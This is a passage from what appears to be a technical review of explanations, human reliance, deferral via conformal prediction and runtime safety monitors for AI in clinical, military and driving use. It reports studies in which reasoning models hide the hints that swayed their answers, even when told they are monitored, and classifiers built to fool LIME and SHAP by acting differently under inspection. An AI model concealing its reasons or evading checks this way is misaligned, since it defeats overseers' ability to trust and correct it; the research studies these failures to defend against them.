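| Feature attribution | Counts the breaths again, because the advice depends on them | Checks whether irrelevant details, such as the clinic's name, score highly across many cases | Sees which recorded findings probably affected the advice |
| Counterfactual | Sees that a small counting error could change the treatment | Tests whether the advice changes at the guideline's limit for each age group | Corrects or adds a fact and sees whether the advice changes |
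| Citation | Opens the page and checks the child's age group and the dose | Checks that the documents are current and support the advice | Establishes which edition the assistant used |
| Written reasoning | Looks for a step that does not fit the child in the room | Looks for repeated mistakes in a sample of cases | Compares the stated reasons with what the physician knew |

Suppose the child then has a severe allergic reaction. An older record mentions a penicillin allergy, but the clinic's software never sent it to the assistant. Feature attribution cannot reveal the missing record, because it scores only what was in the notes. The citation is correct for a child without the allergy. The written reasoning does not mention allergies, and an attentive physician might have noticed that omission.

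The counterfactual is the most useful to the investigator, who can add the allergy to the saved notes and run the assistant again several times. If the assistant now consistently recommends a different drug, the main fault was probably in the data feed. If it still recommends amoxicillin, sending the full record would not have prevented the accident. This test requires the same model version and instructions, so it cannot be run if the vendor has withdrawn the model.

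The physician would have benefited most from the line "No allergy information received". An ordinary program that checks for empty fields could produce this line reliably, whereas none of the four methods does.

### Three jobs in a safety argument

An explanation can help engineers find faults before release, help a user catch an error, or support an investigation. Each job requires different evidence.

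Before release, engineers mainly use explanations to decide what to test next. If the clinic's name scored highly in an explanation, they could change it in a thousand cases, count how often the advice changed, and include that count in the safety argument. A misleading explanation could waste their time or lead them to miss a fault, and a set of sensible-looking explanations is only weak evidence that no fault exists. EASA considers explainability impractical without the confidence provided by what it calls learning assurance, the evidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. Deployers of closed models have little such evidence, and explanations of individual answers cannot replace it.

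To support the second job, a deployer has to show that the explanation improves appropriate reliance. Evidence that it increases trust is not enough. EASA lists building trust as one purpose of explanations, but notes that a warning about a malfunction will not increase the user's trust in the system. Such a warning may still be what the user needs to catch an error.

Investigators can wait days for an explanation, but it has to rest on what the system recorded at the time. If, after an accident, they ask a language model why it gave its advice, it will generate new text, which is not a record of the original process. EASA also wants data from normal operation. Airlines could use this data to see how crews work with the system, and manufacturers could use it to check whether the system's inputs have drifted from the conditions they designed it for.

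### A transparency model from military teaming

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, developed a model of what a display should tell the operator of an autonomous system. They started from Mica Endsley's three levels of situation awareness: perception, comprehension and projection. Their own model has three corresponding levels of information:

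1. the system's current state, goals and proposed actions
2. its reasoning and the constraints it considered
3. the outcomes it predicts, with their likelihood and uncertainty

Unlike Endsley's levels of situation awareness, which build on one another, the three levels of agent transparency are separate kinds of information. Chen and colleagues suggest that when time is short, an operator may need only the proposed action and its predicted outcome.

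A military planning assistant might propose a flight route. Level 1 would show the route, Level 2 might show that it avoids three known air-defence sites, and Level 3 would show the expected arrival time and remaining fuel. An officer who knows of a fourth site could see from Level 2 that the plan had left it out. With only Levels 1 and 3, the officer would see a plausible route and a reassuring forecast. Omitting Level 2 when a decision is urgent can therefore remove the information that would have exposed the error.

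*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes an operator who sees that a system's plan takes account of three constraints, knows from an intelligence report that one is unimportant, and tells the system to ignore it. The paper also describes a display for a simulated robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad. Level 1 included the robot's location, resources and goal. Level 2 included the main reason for its current action, such as saving time, and Level 3 included its projected resource use and arrival time. The display also showed the robot's assessment of what the squad was doing, so soldiers could notice errors. The researchers planned to add controls for changing the priority of constraints, which would bring the display closer to the two-way interface that Kong and colleagues propose.

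Chen and colleagues expect transparency to lower trust in some cases, because a good display should make the operator trust an unreliable system less. They also list the case where an operator rejects a wrong suggestion but replaces it with another mistake. Level 2 information could help here by showing which part of the plan needs correcting. Because more information takes longer to read, they suggest that the system calculate projections for the operator and that designers combine information in graphics.

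A foundation model makes Level 2 harder to fill in. The infantry robot chose its actions by ranking a set of motives, so its display could show the one that ranked highest. A language model has no such ranking, so the planning assistant's reasons would usually have to come from its own written account. A conventional program can provide some of the information more reliably, by calculating the fuel for the proposed route and listing the air-defence sites in the data the model received. The officer could then spot a site missing from the data, though the list would not show whether the model had considered the sites that were included.

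## Whether explanations are true and whether they help

When a planning assistant explains a route to an officer, the reasons it gives may not be what produced the route. Even if they are, they may not help the officer spot a bad plan. A fluent explanation makes both problems easy to miss. Researchers test whether an explanation is true by experimenting on the model, and whether it helps by experimenting on people.

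### What makes an explanation faithful

An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the output. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats this as a question of how information travels through the model. When reasoning is faithful, the facts in the request affect the answer through the written steps. Otherwise, the model can go straight from the request to the answer, and the steps may look sensible, and even match the answer, without having produced it.

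*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) points out that a driving model may drive better when it writes out its reasoning, even if the text does not reflect how it chose its path. A supplier therefore cannot show that the reasoning is true just by showing that it improves driving.

### Planting a hint

Nobody can yet compare a large model's reasoning with everything it computed, so researchers usually plant a cause and see whether the reasoning mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes the most common version:

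1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. Keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The best-known results come from Yanda Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When a hint in the prompt led a model to switch its answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in only 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%, which did not consistently rise with model size.

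These rates depend heavily on how the test is done. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice the earlier one, probably because the hints were more explicit and the judge accepted more as an acknowledgement. The model may also have changed. Even on the same 10,276 switched answers, one automated judge found an acknowledgement in 69.7% and another method found one in 82.6%. A supplier's claim that its model is "80% faithful" therefore means little unless the supplier also says which hints and which judge it used.

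The reasoning also acknowledged some kinds of hint more often than others: an answer key obtained without authorisation in 79.4% of cases, a professor's opinion in 53.9%, and the model's own supposed earlier answer in 35.5%. Social pressure like the professor's opinion is common in clinics. A tool such as AI Consult reads notes that already contain the clinician's diagnosis, so it might agree because the clinician wrote it, but give only medical reasons. The clinician would then mistake its agreement for an independent second opinion.

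Users may also see less of a model's reasoning than the researchers did. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that a hint had influenced. In 55.4% of them, the model's reasoning mentioned the hint but the visible answer did not. A product that hides or summarises the reasoning could therefore remove the only text that would have warned the user. In another 11.8%, neither the reasoning nor the answer mentioned the hint.

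Most of these tests put the hint in the user's message, but a working assistant also reads emails, records and search results. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models information about a user's preferences, such as political views, either in the message or through a software tool (*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*). When an answer followed the preference, every model was less likely to state that it was tailoring the answer if the information had come through the tool, by between 8 and 77 percentage points. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap. A military planning tool that behaved the same way could find a commander's favourite route in an old email, recommend it, and give only fuel and timing as reasons.

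### Medical answers

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. When a question included a hint naming a wrong option, the models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint. Claude mentioned it about half the time but still chose the wrong option in 80% of cases. When an answer is wrong, a faithful explanation helps only if somebody reads it and acts on it.

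Afolabi and colleagues also asked each model to list its reasoning steps and quote the part of the question that each step relied on. They then hid one quoted passage at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. This suggests, but does not prove, that many of the stated reasons did not affect the answer, because hiding one of two redundant symptoms changes nothing even if the model used both. The researchers therefore accept that their figure is a lower bound on the share of quoted passages that the models used.

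The same problem complicates a result in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), which tested models on 150 medical exam questions. Correct answers often had less faithful explanations than incorrect ones. This may be because easy questions contain more redundant clues. Either way, a hospital cannot infer from a model's high exam score that its explanations are true.

### How much the hint test proves

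A low score on the hint test is stronger evidence than a high one. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) warns that a model may mention every hint and still leave out other causes of its answer, or include steps that played no part in it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A short text has to omit something, and an incomplete account is not necessarily false. This is a fair objection to calling such reasoning dishonest, but it is less reassuring for safety, because a physician who never learns of the hint cannot discount it.

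Planted hints are also artificial, but models give unfaithful explanations without them too. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found models reaching answers through plainly illogical steps that they presented as sound. When the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet review its own work in a separate session, it flagged all 13 questions in which people had confirmed such a step, but also 40 others. A deployer relying on this check would therefore face about three false alarms for every real one.

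The most favourable evidence comes from a different kind of test. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. If a model says that it diagnosed heart disease because of the patient's age, the observer should expect a different answer for a younger patient. The researchers measured how often observers predicted correctly with the explanation (*A*₁) and without it (*A*₀), and calculated the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

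(*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀)

An explanation that raised correct predictions from 70% to 79% would score 30%, because it gained 9 of the 30 possible percentage points. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, scores ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also improved predictions more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about it that other models lack.

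However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes of the two groups, it swerved. The observers in this study were language models, so the scores do not show how much a physician or pilot would learn from the same text.

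### Driving models that write before they act

Some driving models write a sentence about the scene and then produce a path for the car, so researchers can compare the words with the actions. In NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), software converts the planned path into basic actions such as braking or steering left, infers the intended actions from the text, and gives a score of 1 if the two match in both speed and direction and 0 otherwise. NVIDIA also had another model grade the quality of the reasoning, and tried different rewards in training.

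| What the training rewarded | Reasoning quality (0 to 5) | Agreement between reasoning and path (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (imitation only) | 3.1 | 0.62 |
| Reasoning quality | 4.5 | 0.53 |
| Reasoning quality and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 |

Training only for better reasoning made the explanations more convincing but less accurate about what the car would do. A carmaker that judged them by how good they sounded would have chosen the less accurate version.

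Agreement between the text and the path is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, as Foutter and colleagues explain, because the model may produce each separately from the same camera images. To find out whether the path depends on the text, researchers have to change the text and leave the images alone. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did this with four models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They replaced "nudge left" with "nudge right", for example, and measured how much the path changed, subtracting the effect of a harmless rewording. They compared this with the change in the path when they blanked out the cameras.

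In Alpamayo-1.5, NVIDIA's newer model, rewriting the decision moved the path by 19% of that yardstick. In two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, deleting the text or replacing it with dots moved the path much more (16% on average) than changing its meaning did (3%). AutoVLA's path matched its own text in 187 of 202 scenes, while Alpamayo-1.5's did so in only 71 of 155, no better than chance. AutoVLA's text therefore described the path well, but what it said had little influence on the path. Such text could help a passenger anticipate the car's next move, though an engineer could not use it to find out why the car made that move.

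The low figure for Alpamayo-1.5 may be partly due to the measure, which records only whether the path ends to the left or right of the car. A small nudge to the right on a road that bends left could count as a contradiction. But the typical endpoints of the "left" and "right" paths were only a centimetre apart, so the stated direction was almost useless for predicting where the car would go.

Explanations matter most when something unusual happens, and results in such cases are poor. Foutter and colleagues used AI to edit hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 driving scenes. Alpamayo-1.5 responded appropriately in its text in 16.9% of cases and in its path in 15.4%. It did both, and the text accounted for the path, in only 4.6%. A planner that the researchers had trained to be faithful did so in 7.6%, but with so few scenes the difference is between about three successes and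 five. The models had also never seen AI-edited images in training, so the test is weak evidence of how often they would miss a real cyclist.

### Attribution that misses a bias

Feature attribution can also be wrong, even though it does not rely on the model's own account. SHAP and a related method, LIME, run a model on many altered versions of a case. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) noticed that these altered versions often look unlike real cases, and built classifiers that exploited the difference. The classifiers decided by race when given a real person's data and by a harmless feature when given an altered version. The explanations then attributed the decisions to the harmless feature.

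A supplier would have to set up that deception on purpose, but accidental biases can also escape notice. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained image classifiers to depend on irrelevant signals. The explanation methods they tested were ineffective at detecting this dependence when the user did not know which signal to look for, especially if it was something like a slight background blur. Some methods also indicated a dependence that did not exist. Attribution scores that show no problem are therefore weak evidence that a model is free of biases nobody has thought to look for.

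### What explanations do to decisions

Even an explanation that exposes an error may not help. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 US hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure with chest X-rays. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from deliberately biased models, one of which diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of what had supposedly influenced the prediction. For the biased models, the heat maps highlighted parts of the image unrelated to the disease.

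The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time on their own. Biased predictions reduced their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanatory heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. The difference of 2.3 points was not significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heat maps gave clinicians a reason to reject the biased advice, but most of the harm remained. With an unbiased model, accuracy rose by 2.9 points without heat maps and by 4.4 points with them.

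Other experiments found that explanations make people more willing to accept an answer whether or not it is right. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reported this when people worked with an AI about as accurate as they were to judge the tone of reviews and answer law school admission questions. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reported the same for language models in an experiment with 308 people. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

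A general rise in reliance can be good or bad, depending on how often the model is wrong. Suppose explanations raise the share of wrong outputs people accept from 40% to 60%, and lower the share of right outputs they reject from 2% to 1%. If the model is wrong in 2% of cases, the team makes about 0.6 fewer errors per 100 cases. If the model is wrong in 10%, the team makes about 1.1 more. Even when the total falls, the team misses more of the model's errors, which may be the dangerous ones.

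### When checking is cheaper than redoing the task

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. With a hard maze, people who saw an explanation over-relied on the AI less than people who saw only its answer, but with an easy maze the explanation made no clear difference. Making the explanation harder to use weakened the benefit, and paying people more for correct answers reduced over-reliance. The researchers conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it.

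*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes a related condition, that an explanation helps only as far as it lets a person verify the answer. Checking whether a route marked on a maze hits a wall takes far less effort than finding a route. A heat map on an X-ray doesn't save effort in this way, because the clinician still has to read the X-ray to know whether the highlighted area matters.

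By this standard, explanations are of little help to a driver deciding whether a voice command is safe. The driver already knows the doors should stay locked at speed, and listening to reasons takes longer than judging the command. A short status message such as "Lane assist is off" would help more, because the driver may not otherwise know what the car has done. An explanation is more useful after a refusal, when it can stop the driver repeating the command.

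Explanations can help a clinician check some details quickly, but none makes the whole diagnosis quick to check. A link to the right page of a guideline lets the clinician check a dose in seconds, and a counterfactual that depends on the breathing rate can prompt a recount that takes a minute. To verify that a child has pneumonia and not something the notes omit, the clinician has to examine the child and ask the questions again.

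Military planners are in a similar position. An officer can spot a dangerous crossing at a glance on a map of the route and the known air-defence sites, and a conventional program can recalculate the fuel. It is much harder to verify that the plan as a whole is good, because the officer would have to consider the alternatives, which takes up most of the 19 minutes that people typically needed to make a plan themselves.

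Easy checks also make faithfulness less important. If a guideline does recommend the dose, the link is useful even if the model never used that page. But a user cannot check "I weighed the risks and chose the northern route" against anything outside the model, so that explanation is useful only if it is true. The hint tests are most worrying for explanations of this kind.

### Remedies and their costs

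Designers can make people think before they accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, had 199 participants choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before seeing its advice, some had to ask for it, and some had to wait for it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing an answer and explanation straight away. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and the designs mainly helped those who enjoy effortful thinking. Deciding first takes time that a driver does not have. It may also make people stick with their first idea, so a hospital that adopts it should watch for good advice that clinicians ignore.

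Another remedy is to show the evidence against a recommendation as well as the evidence for it. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*, where 80 crowd workers checked factual claims. Workers who read a model's explanation were faster than those who read search results and about as accurate overall, but they followed the explanation too readily when it was wrong. Showing arguments for both sides reduced this over-reliance but did no better than showing search results, so a clinical assistant that can link to a reliable guideline may gain little from also presenting both sides. The same model also writes both arguments, so if it was never given a patient's allergy, the allergy will be missing from both.

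Designers can also match the amount of detail to the time available. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024) had people solve logic puzzles and found that which kinds of help were worthwhile depended on time pressure and on whether a person tended to over-rely on the AI. A system that adapted to over-reliance would have to estimate each user's habits, and could withhold a warning from someone it had misjudged.

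In a moving car, the driver's reading speed limits how detailed an explanation can be. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that the model writes 40 tokens, or roughly 30 words, in 70 milliseconds, which is most of its total delay of 99 milliseconds. A driver would need seven or eight seconds to read the same text, about as long as drivers had to take over the car in the simulator study of Level 3 automation.

### Measuring the team

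Developers often ask users whether they trust an explanation or find it satisfying. The resulting scores can reveal a confusing interface, but they are poor evidence of safety. Afolabi and colleagues had five physicians and ten laypeople rate the three models' answers to 30 patients' questions. The physicians saw clear differences in accuracy and potential harm, but the laypeople rated all three models about equally well. Laypeople also tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them as more complete and accurate.

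Experts' opinions of a tool also cannot replace measurements of how well they perform with it. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) found in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* that people's ratings of an AI did not predict how well they made decisions with it. Their performance at guessing the AI's output, a common substitute for a real task, did not predict this either.

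Kong and colleagues recommend evaluating explainable interfaces at three levels: the model, the human user and the team's task. For a safety argument, the task results matter most. A trial should compare people working alone, with a recommendation, and with both a recommendation and an explanation, because only the difference between the last two conditions isolates the explanation's effect. It should report separately how often people accept wrong outputs and reject correct ones. It should also record how long decisions take and how severe the remaining errors are.

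To have an 80% chance of detecting that an explanation cuts the acceptance of wrong advice from 40% to 20%, such a trial would need about 80 wrong recommendations in each group, and more if the same clinicians judged several of them. If the model is wrong in 5% of cases, that means about 1,600 cases per group. Planting errors in half of the cases would reduce this to about 160, but clinicians who meet that many errors may check the advice more carefully than they would at work.

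## Asking a human for help, and automatic limits during operation

A trial of a human-AI team can show how often errors get through, but it doesn't prevent them. Deployers can add two protections that act while the system runs. The system can hand a case to a person when the model's confidence is low, and it can have limits that apply regardless of the model's confidence, such as the speed-based block on a car's door locks.

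### Calibration, abstention and deferral

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Neural networks can be overconfident, and their confidence often becomes less reliable in settings unlike their training data. The error rate of a rule such as "ask a person when confidence is below 80%" is therefore unknown until somebody has checked the rule against real cases, as Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra explain in *ENCP* (2026). A model's confidence can also be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone find its mistakes, for example if the model gives every diagnosis 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time.

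A system can abstain, giving no answer when its confidence is too low, or defer, passing the case to someone else. Deferral helps only if that person is likely to do better. In learning to defer, developers train the system on both the model's and people's past answers so that it can estimate who should take each case. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) proposes a method that doesn't need this training. The system accepts the model's answer if a statistical test leaves only one plausible option. Otherwise, it chooses one of several human experts based on the mistakes each tends to make. For example, a scan that could show either of two diseases would go to the doctor who is best at telling them apart.

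### Conformal prediction

The statistical test is conformal prediction. It turns a model's confidence into a short list of options that contains the right one at a chosen rate, even if the model is badly calibrated. Suppose a carmaker wants the list to contain the right response to at least 90% of spoken requests, and so accepts a miss rate *α* of 0.1. It would proceed as follows:

1. Collect *n* calibration cases from the intended setting, each with a known right option.
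2. Score each case as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option.
3. Sort the scores and take the ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉-th smallest as the threshold *q*, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new request, score every option as 1 minus its probability and keep those that score at most *q*.
5. Act if exactly one option remains, and otherwise ask.

With 99 calibration cases, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that score is 0.7, every option with a probability of at least 0.3 stays on the list. Suppose a passenger says "let some air in", and the model gives 0.55 to opening a window, 0.35 to turning on the fan and 0.10 to opening the sunroof. The first two options remain, so the car asks which one the passenger wants. For "open my window a bit", the probabilities might be 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05. Only opening the window remains, so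 the car opens it without asking.

The method works because, if the new request comes from the same source as the 99 calibration cases, the score of its right option is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. That score therefore has a 90% chance of being one of the 90 lowest, in which case the right option stays on the list.

Stricter targets need more calibration cases. To miss at most one request in 1,000, the carmaker needs at least 999 cases. With fewer, the third step would need a score beyond the end of the sorted list, so every option stays and the car always asks. A target of one miss in ten million would take almost ten million cases, so conformal prediction has the same scaling problem as failure-free testing.

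### Limits of the guarantee

The 90% is an average over all requests. If 95% of requests are ordinary and the list contains the right response to 94% of those, it could contain the right response to only 14% of the rare, dangerous ones and still reach 90% overall. A carmaker could calibrate separately for dangerous requests, but it would need enough examples of them and a reliable way to recognise them.

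The error rate can also be much higher than 10% when the system acts alone. Suppose it asks for help with 80% of requests, always with the right option on the list, and acts alone on the other 20%. It could get half of that 20% wrong and still meet the target.

The guarantee also averages over the calibration sets the carmaker might have collected. With one set of 99 cases, the true rate will usually be between 83% and 95%. A larger set narrows this range, and a more cautious threshold can make it very likely that the true rate meets the target.

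Calibration cases, like test cases, must resemble actual use, and a model update can change all the scores. The deployer therefore has to keep checking how well the list performs after approval and recalibrate when conditions change.

Finally, the person has to answer correctly. If the car asks for help with 30% of requests and passengers choose wrongly in a tenth of those, up to another 3% of requests go wrong. People can make mistakes after any handover, but this one also depends on how they use a list of options. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that this is poorly understood, and that research on the method has put the guarantee ahead of other things that matter to decision makers, such as the consequences of a wrong decision.

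### Robots that ask

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced conformal prediction to robot planning with language models. Its system, KnowNo, has a model write four possible next steps and adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". If someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter, both may stay on the list. The robot then asks which one the person means.

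In a kitchen test with a target of 85%, KnowNo chose a correct plan in 87% of trials, compared with 62% when the robot never asked for help. It asked in 67% of trials, whereas a simpler method needed help in 81% to do equally well. However, the robot completed the task in only 76% of trials. The guarantee covers the choice of plan, and it assumes that the robot has identified the objects correctly, that it can carry out the plan, and that the human helps faithfully. When Ren and colleagues substituted GPT-3.5, which favoured some answer letters over others, the system still met its target for plans, but the worse model led it to ask for help more often, in 86% of cases.

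Tasks with several steps need a different calibration. If each step's list had an independent 90% chance of including the right option, all the lists in a ten-step task would include the right option only 35% of the time. KnowNo therefore scores each calibration task by its worst step, so that the guarantee covers the whole task.

Later work has tried to reduce the number of questions. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, trained a small language model to move objects in a simulated grid. Before training, it had to ask at every step to meet a 95% target. Ordinary training cut this to 12.7% of steps, and training that also penalised long lists cut it to 9.7%. The results for this last model show how quickly questions increase with a stricter target:

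| Target | Steps where the system asked | Missions planned without asking |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1.0% | 92.2% |
| 90% | 4.4% | 70.3% |
| 95% | 9.7% | 49.8% |
| 96% | 13.3% | 38.3% |

A person might tolerate a question in one mission out of 13, but not in most missions. Even the strictest of these targets allows one mission in 25 to go wrong, which is far too many for a car or an aircraft.

Asking a question also doesn't help if the robot cannot do what the person wants. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, drop KnowNo's assumption that the robot can always carry out the plan. Their system predicts the results of several possible movements, and a model compares them with the instruction to narrow the list of options, which includes "none of the above". If one result remains, the robot acts, and if several remain, it asks what the user meant. If only "none of the above"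 remains, a person takes over the controls, and the robot later learns from the correction. Clarifying questions raised success on ambiguous instructions by about 15 percentage points, which is only three more successes in 20 trials.

*ENCP* applies the method to software that follows written directions through a building. Without help, one navigation model reached its goal in 71.2% of attempts. Success rose to 91.1% when it asked for help 32.3% of the time and to 98.8% when it asked 68.7% of the time. The simulated helper knew the whole building and never made a mistake, so success would probably be lower with a real person. Feliren and colleagues also calibrated the method in some buildings and tested it in others. In five of the six combinations of model and dataset, the share of routes with the right move on every list fell below the target. A delivery robot that moved to a new hospital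 could have the same problem.

Of the three assistants, the voice assistant suits conformal prediction best, because a designer can limit it to a few responses and label the right one for each test request. A clinical assistant can choose from a list of diagnoses, but the list has to include "something else", and someone has to establish the right diagnosis for every calibration case. Conformal prediction is harder to apply to military planning, because several plans may be acceptable and past exercises may not resemble the next war.

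Some vendors also do not reveal the probabilities that the method normally uses. Yuan and colleagues chose an older Gemini model as their checker because it provided them. A deployer can instead ask the model to state its confidence, which keeps the guarantee but may produce longer lists.

A system built from several models can also fail to pass uncertainty from one model to the next. Jha's *Semantic Verification of Foundation Models* gives a military example in which one model has only 30% confidence that a person is holding a gun, but another labels the person a threat. A third reports that the person is ready to take a "shot", meaning a photograph. A system that asks for help only when its last model has low confidence may not ask in this case.

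### Runtime assurance

A model that asks for help only when unsure can still make errors with high confidence. Runtime assurance instead monitors a component in operation and overrides it, or switches to a trusted fallback, when the component nears a safety limit. The review *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026) describes research shifting from proofs before deployment towards runtime checks that intercept a model's output.

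Most such designs descend from the Simplex architecture, which engineers first used to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems. According to *GURU* (2026), they have since extended it to flight control and spacecraft. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that chooses which one is in charge. *ADMITBench* (2026) notes that a later version, Black-Box Simplex, works with controllers whose internals are unavailable. The approach could therefore also suit closed foundation models.

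The fallback can be much less capable than the model. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) separates capability from authority by letting the model propose anything but applying its proposals only while the monitor's conditions hold. A car's fallback might only be able to slow down and stop, which is enough if it takes over in time.

The monitor has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still prevent harm. A car at 70 miles per hour that takes half a second to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 97 metres to stop, so the monitor has to switch at least that far from a stationary obstacle. If the monitor were a language model that took 3.1 seconds to respond, GPT-5.2's average in the Talk2Drive tests, the car would travel another 97 metres before the switch, so the monitor would have to start its check about 194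 metres from the obstacle.

Runtime assurance could also make model updates easier. If the safety argument depends only on the monitor and the fallback, a vendor can replace the model without anyone having to repeat the argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) warns that this works only under certain conditions, which a widely used certification method violates. An update could matter if engineers measured how many dangerous commands a monitor misses by testing it with one model, because the next model may produce different commands that the monitor misses more often.

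Automatic limits on foundation models show promise in tests but still have gaps. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey, reports that a system that checks robot plans against formal rules and repairs the unsafe ones cut unsafe executions from over 90% to under 2.5%. A rate near 2.5% would still mean one unsafe execution in 40. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) describes a monitor for a driving model that compares the planned path with the navigation command, such as "turn left", and switches to a rule-based driver if they conflict. The tests took place in a simulator, which gave the rule-based driver a detailed map and the exact position of every other road user. A real car would have to detect other road users with its own sensors.

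A military supply vehicle could avoid every obstacle and still run out of fuel in a dangerous place, so preventing collisions is not always enough. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a framework that checks whether a command leaves a vehicle able to reach its remaining checkpoints within its budget and without entering a restricted area.

Engineers cannot always write down the limit a monitor should enforce. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), people watch a robot and mark when its behaviour becomes unsafe. Conformal prediction then finds a region that should contain a chosen share of future unsafe states, and a monitor can check whether the robot enters it. If the chosen share is 90%, up to a tenth of unsafe states would still fall outside the region on average.

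### Guardrails and layers of protection

AI developers often call protective measures "guardrails". The word can cover a model's training to refuse requests, a filter on its output or a block on a door lock. The University of York, in *New white paper* (2024), asks whether this is an over-simplistic view of risk control and looks to safety engineering for more specific strategies, especially for general-purpose AI. A roadside guardrail is a single barrier at the edge of a road. Safety engineers usually want several layers of protection, and they need to know which hazard each layer addresses, how often it fails and whether the same fault could defeat another layer. For a car's door locks, the layers might be:

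| Layer | Protection | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Limited access | The assistant can unlock doors but cannot open them | A later update adds the function |
| The model | It refuses to unlock the doors at speed | It misunderstands the request |
| Independent check | A simple program blocks the command above walking pace | The speed reading is wrong |
| Driver | The driver locks the doors again | The driver does not notice |
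| Reducing harm | Seat belts hold the passengers in | A child has undone the belt |

Layered checks are powerful if they fail independently. Suppose a model gives a dangerous command once every 1,000 hours, and two checks each miss one such command in 100. If their misses are unrelated, a dangerous command gets past both once in 10 million hours. But if half of the commands that get past one check also get past the other, one gets past both once in 200,000 hours, or 50 times as often.

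*GURU* cites experience from the nuclear industry, where the main concern is faults shared by all copies of a program, and the established defence is to use different designs. Using different models may not provide enough protection, since they can share training data and design choices. A monitor built on another vendor's model could misread an unusual request in the same way as the model it monitors.

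Some monitors need machine learning. A program can read the speed from a sensor, but a monitor that prevents collisions with cyclists first has to detect them. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest letting such a monitor use AI and guarding it with a series of simpler or different systems, the last of which are conventionally engineered. For example, a radar-based brake can react to an object without identifying it as a cyclist, though it may also brake for harmless objects.

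### Action, decision and human-centred safety

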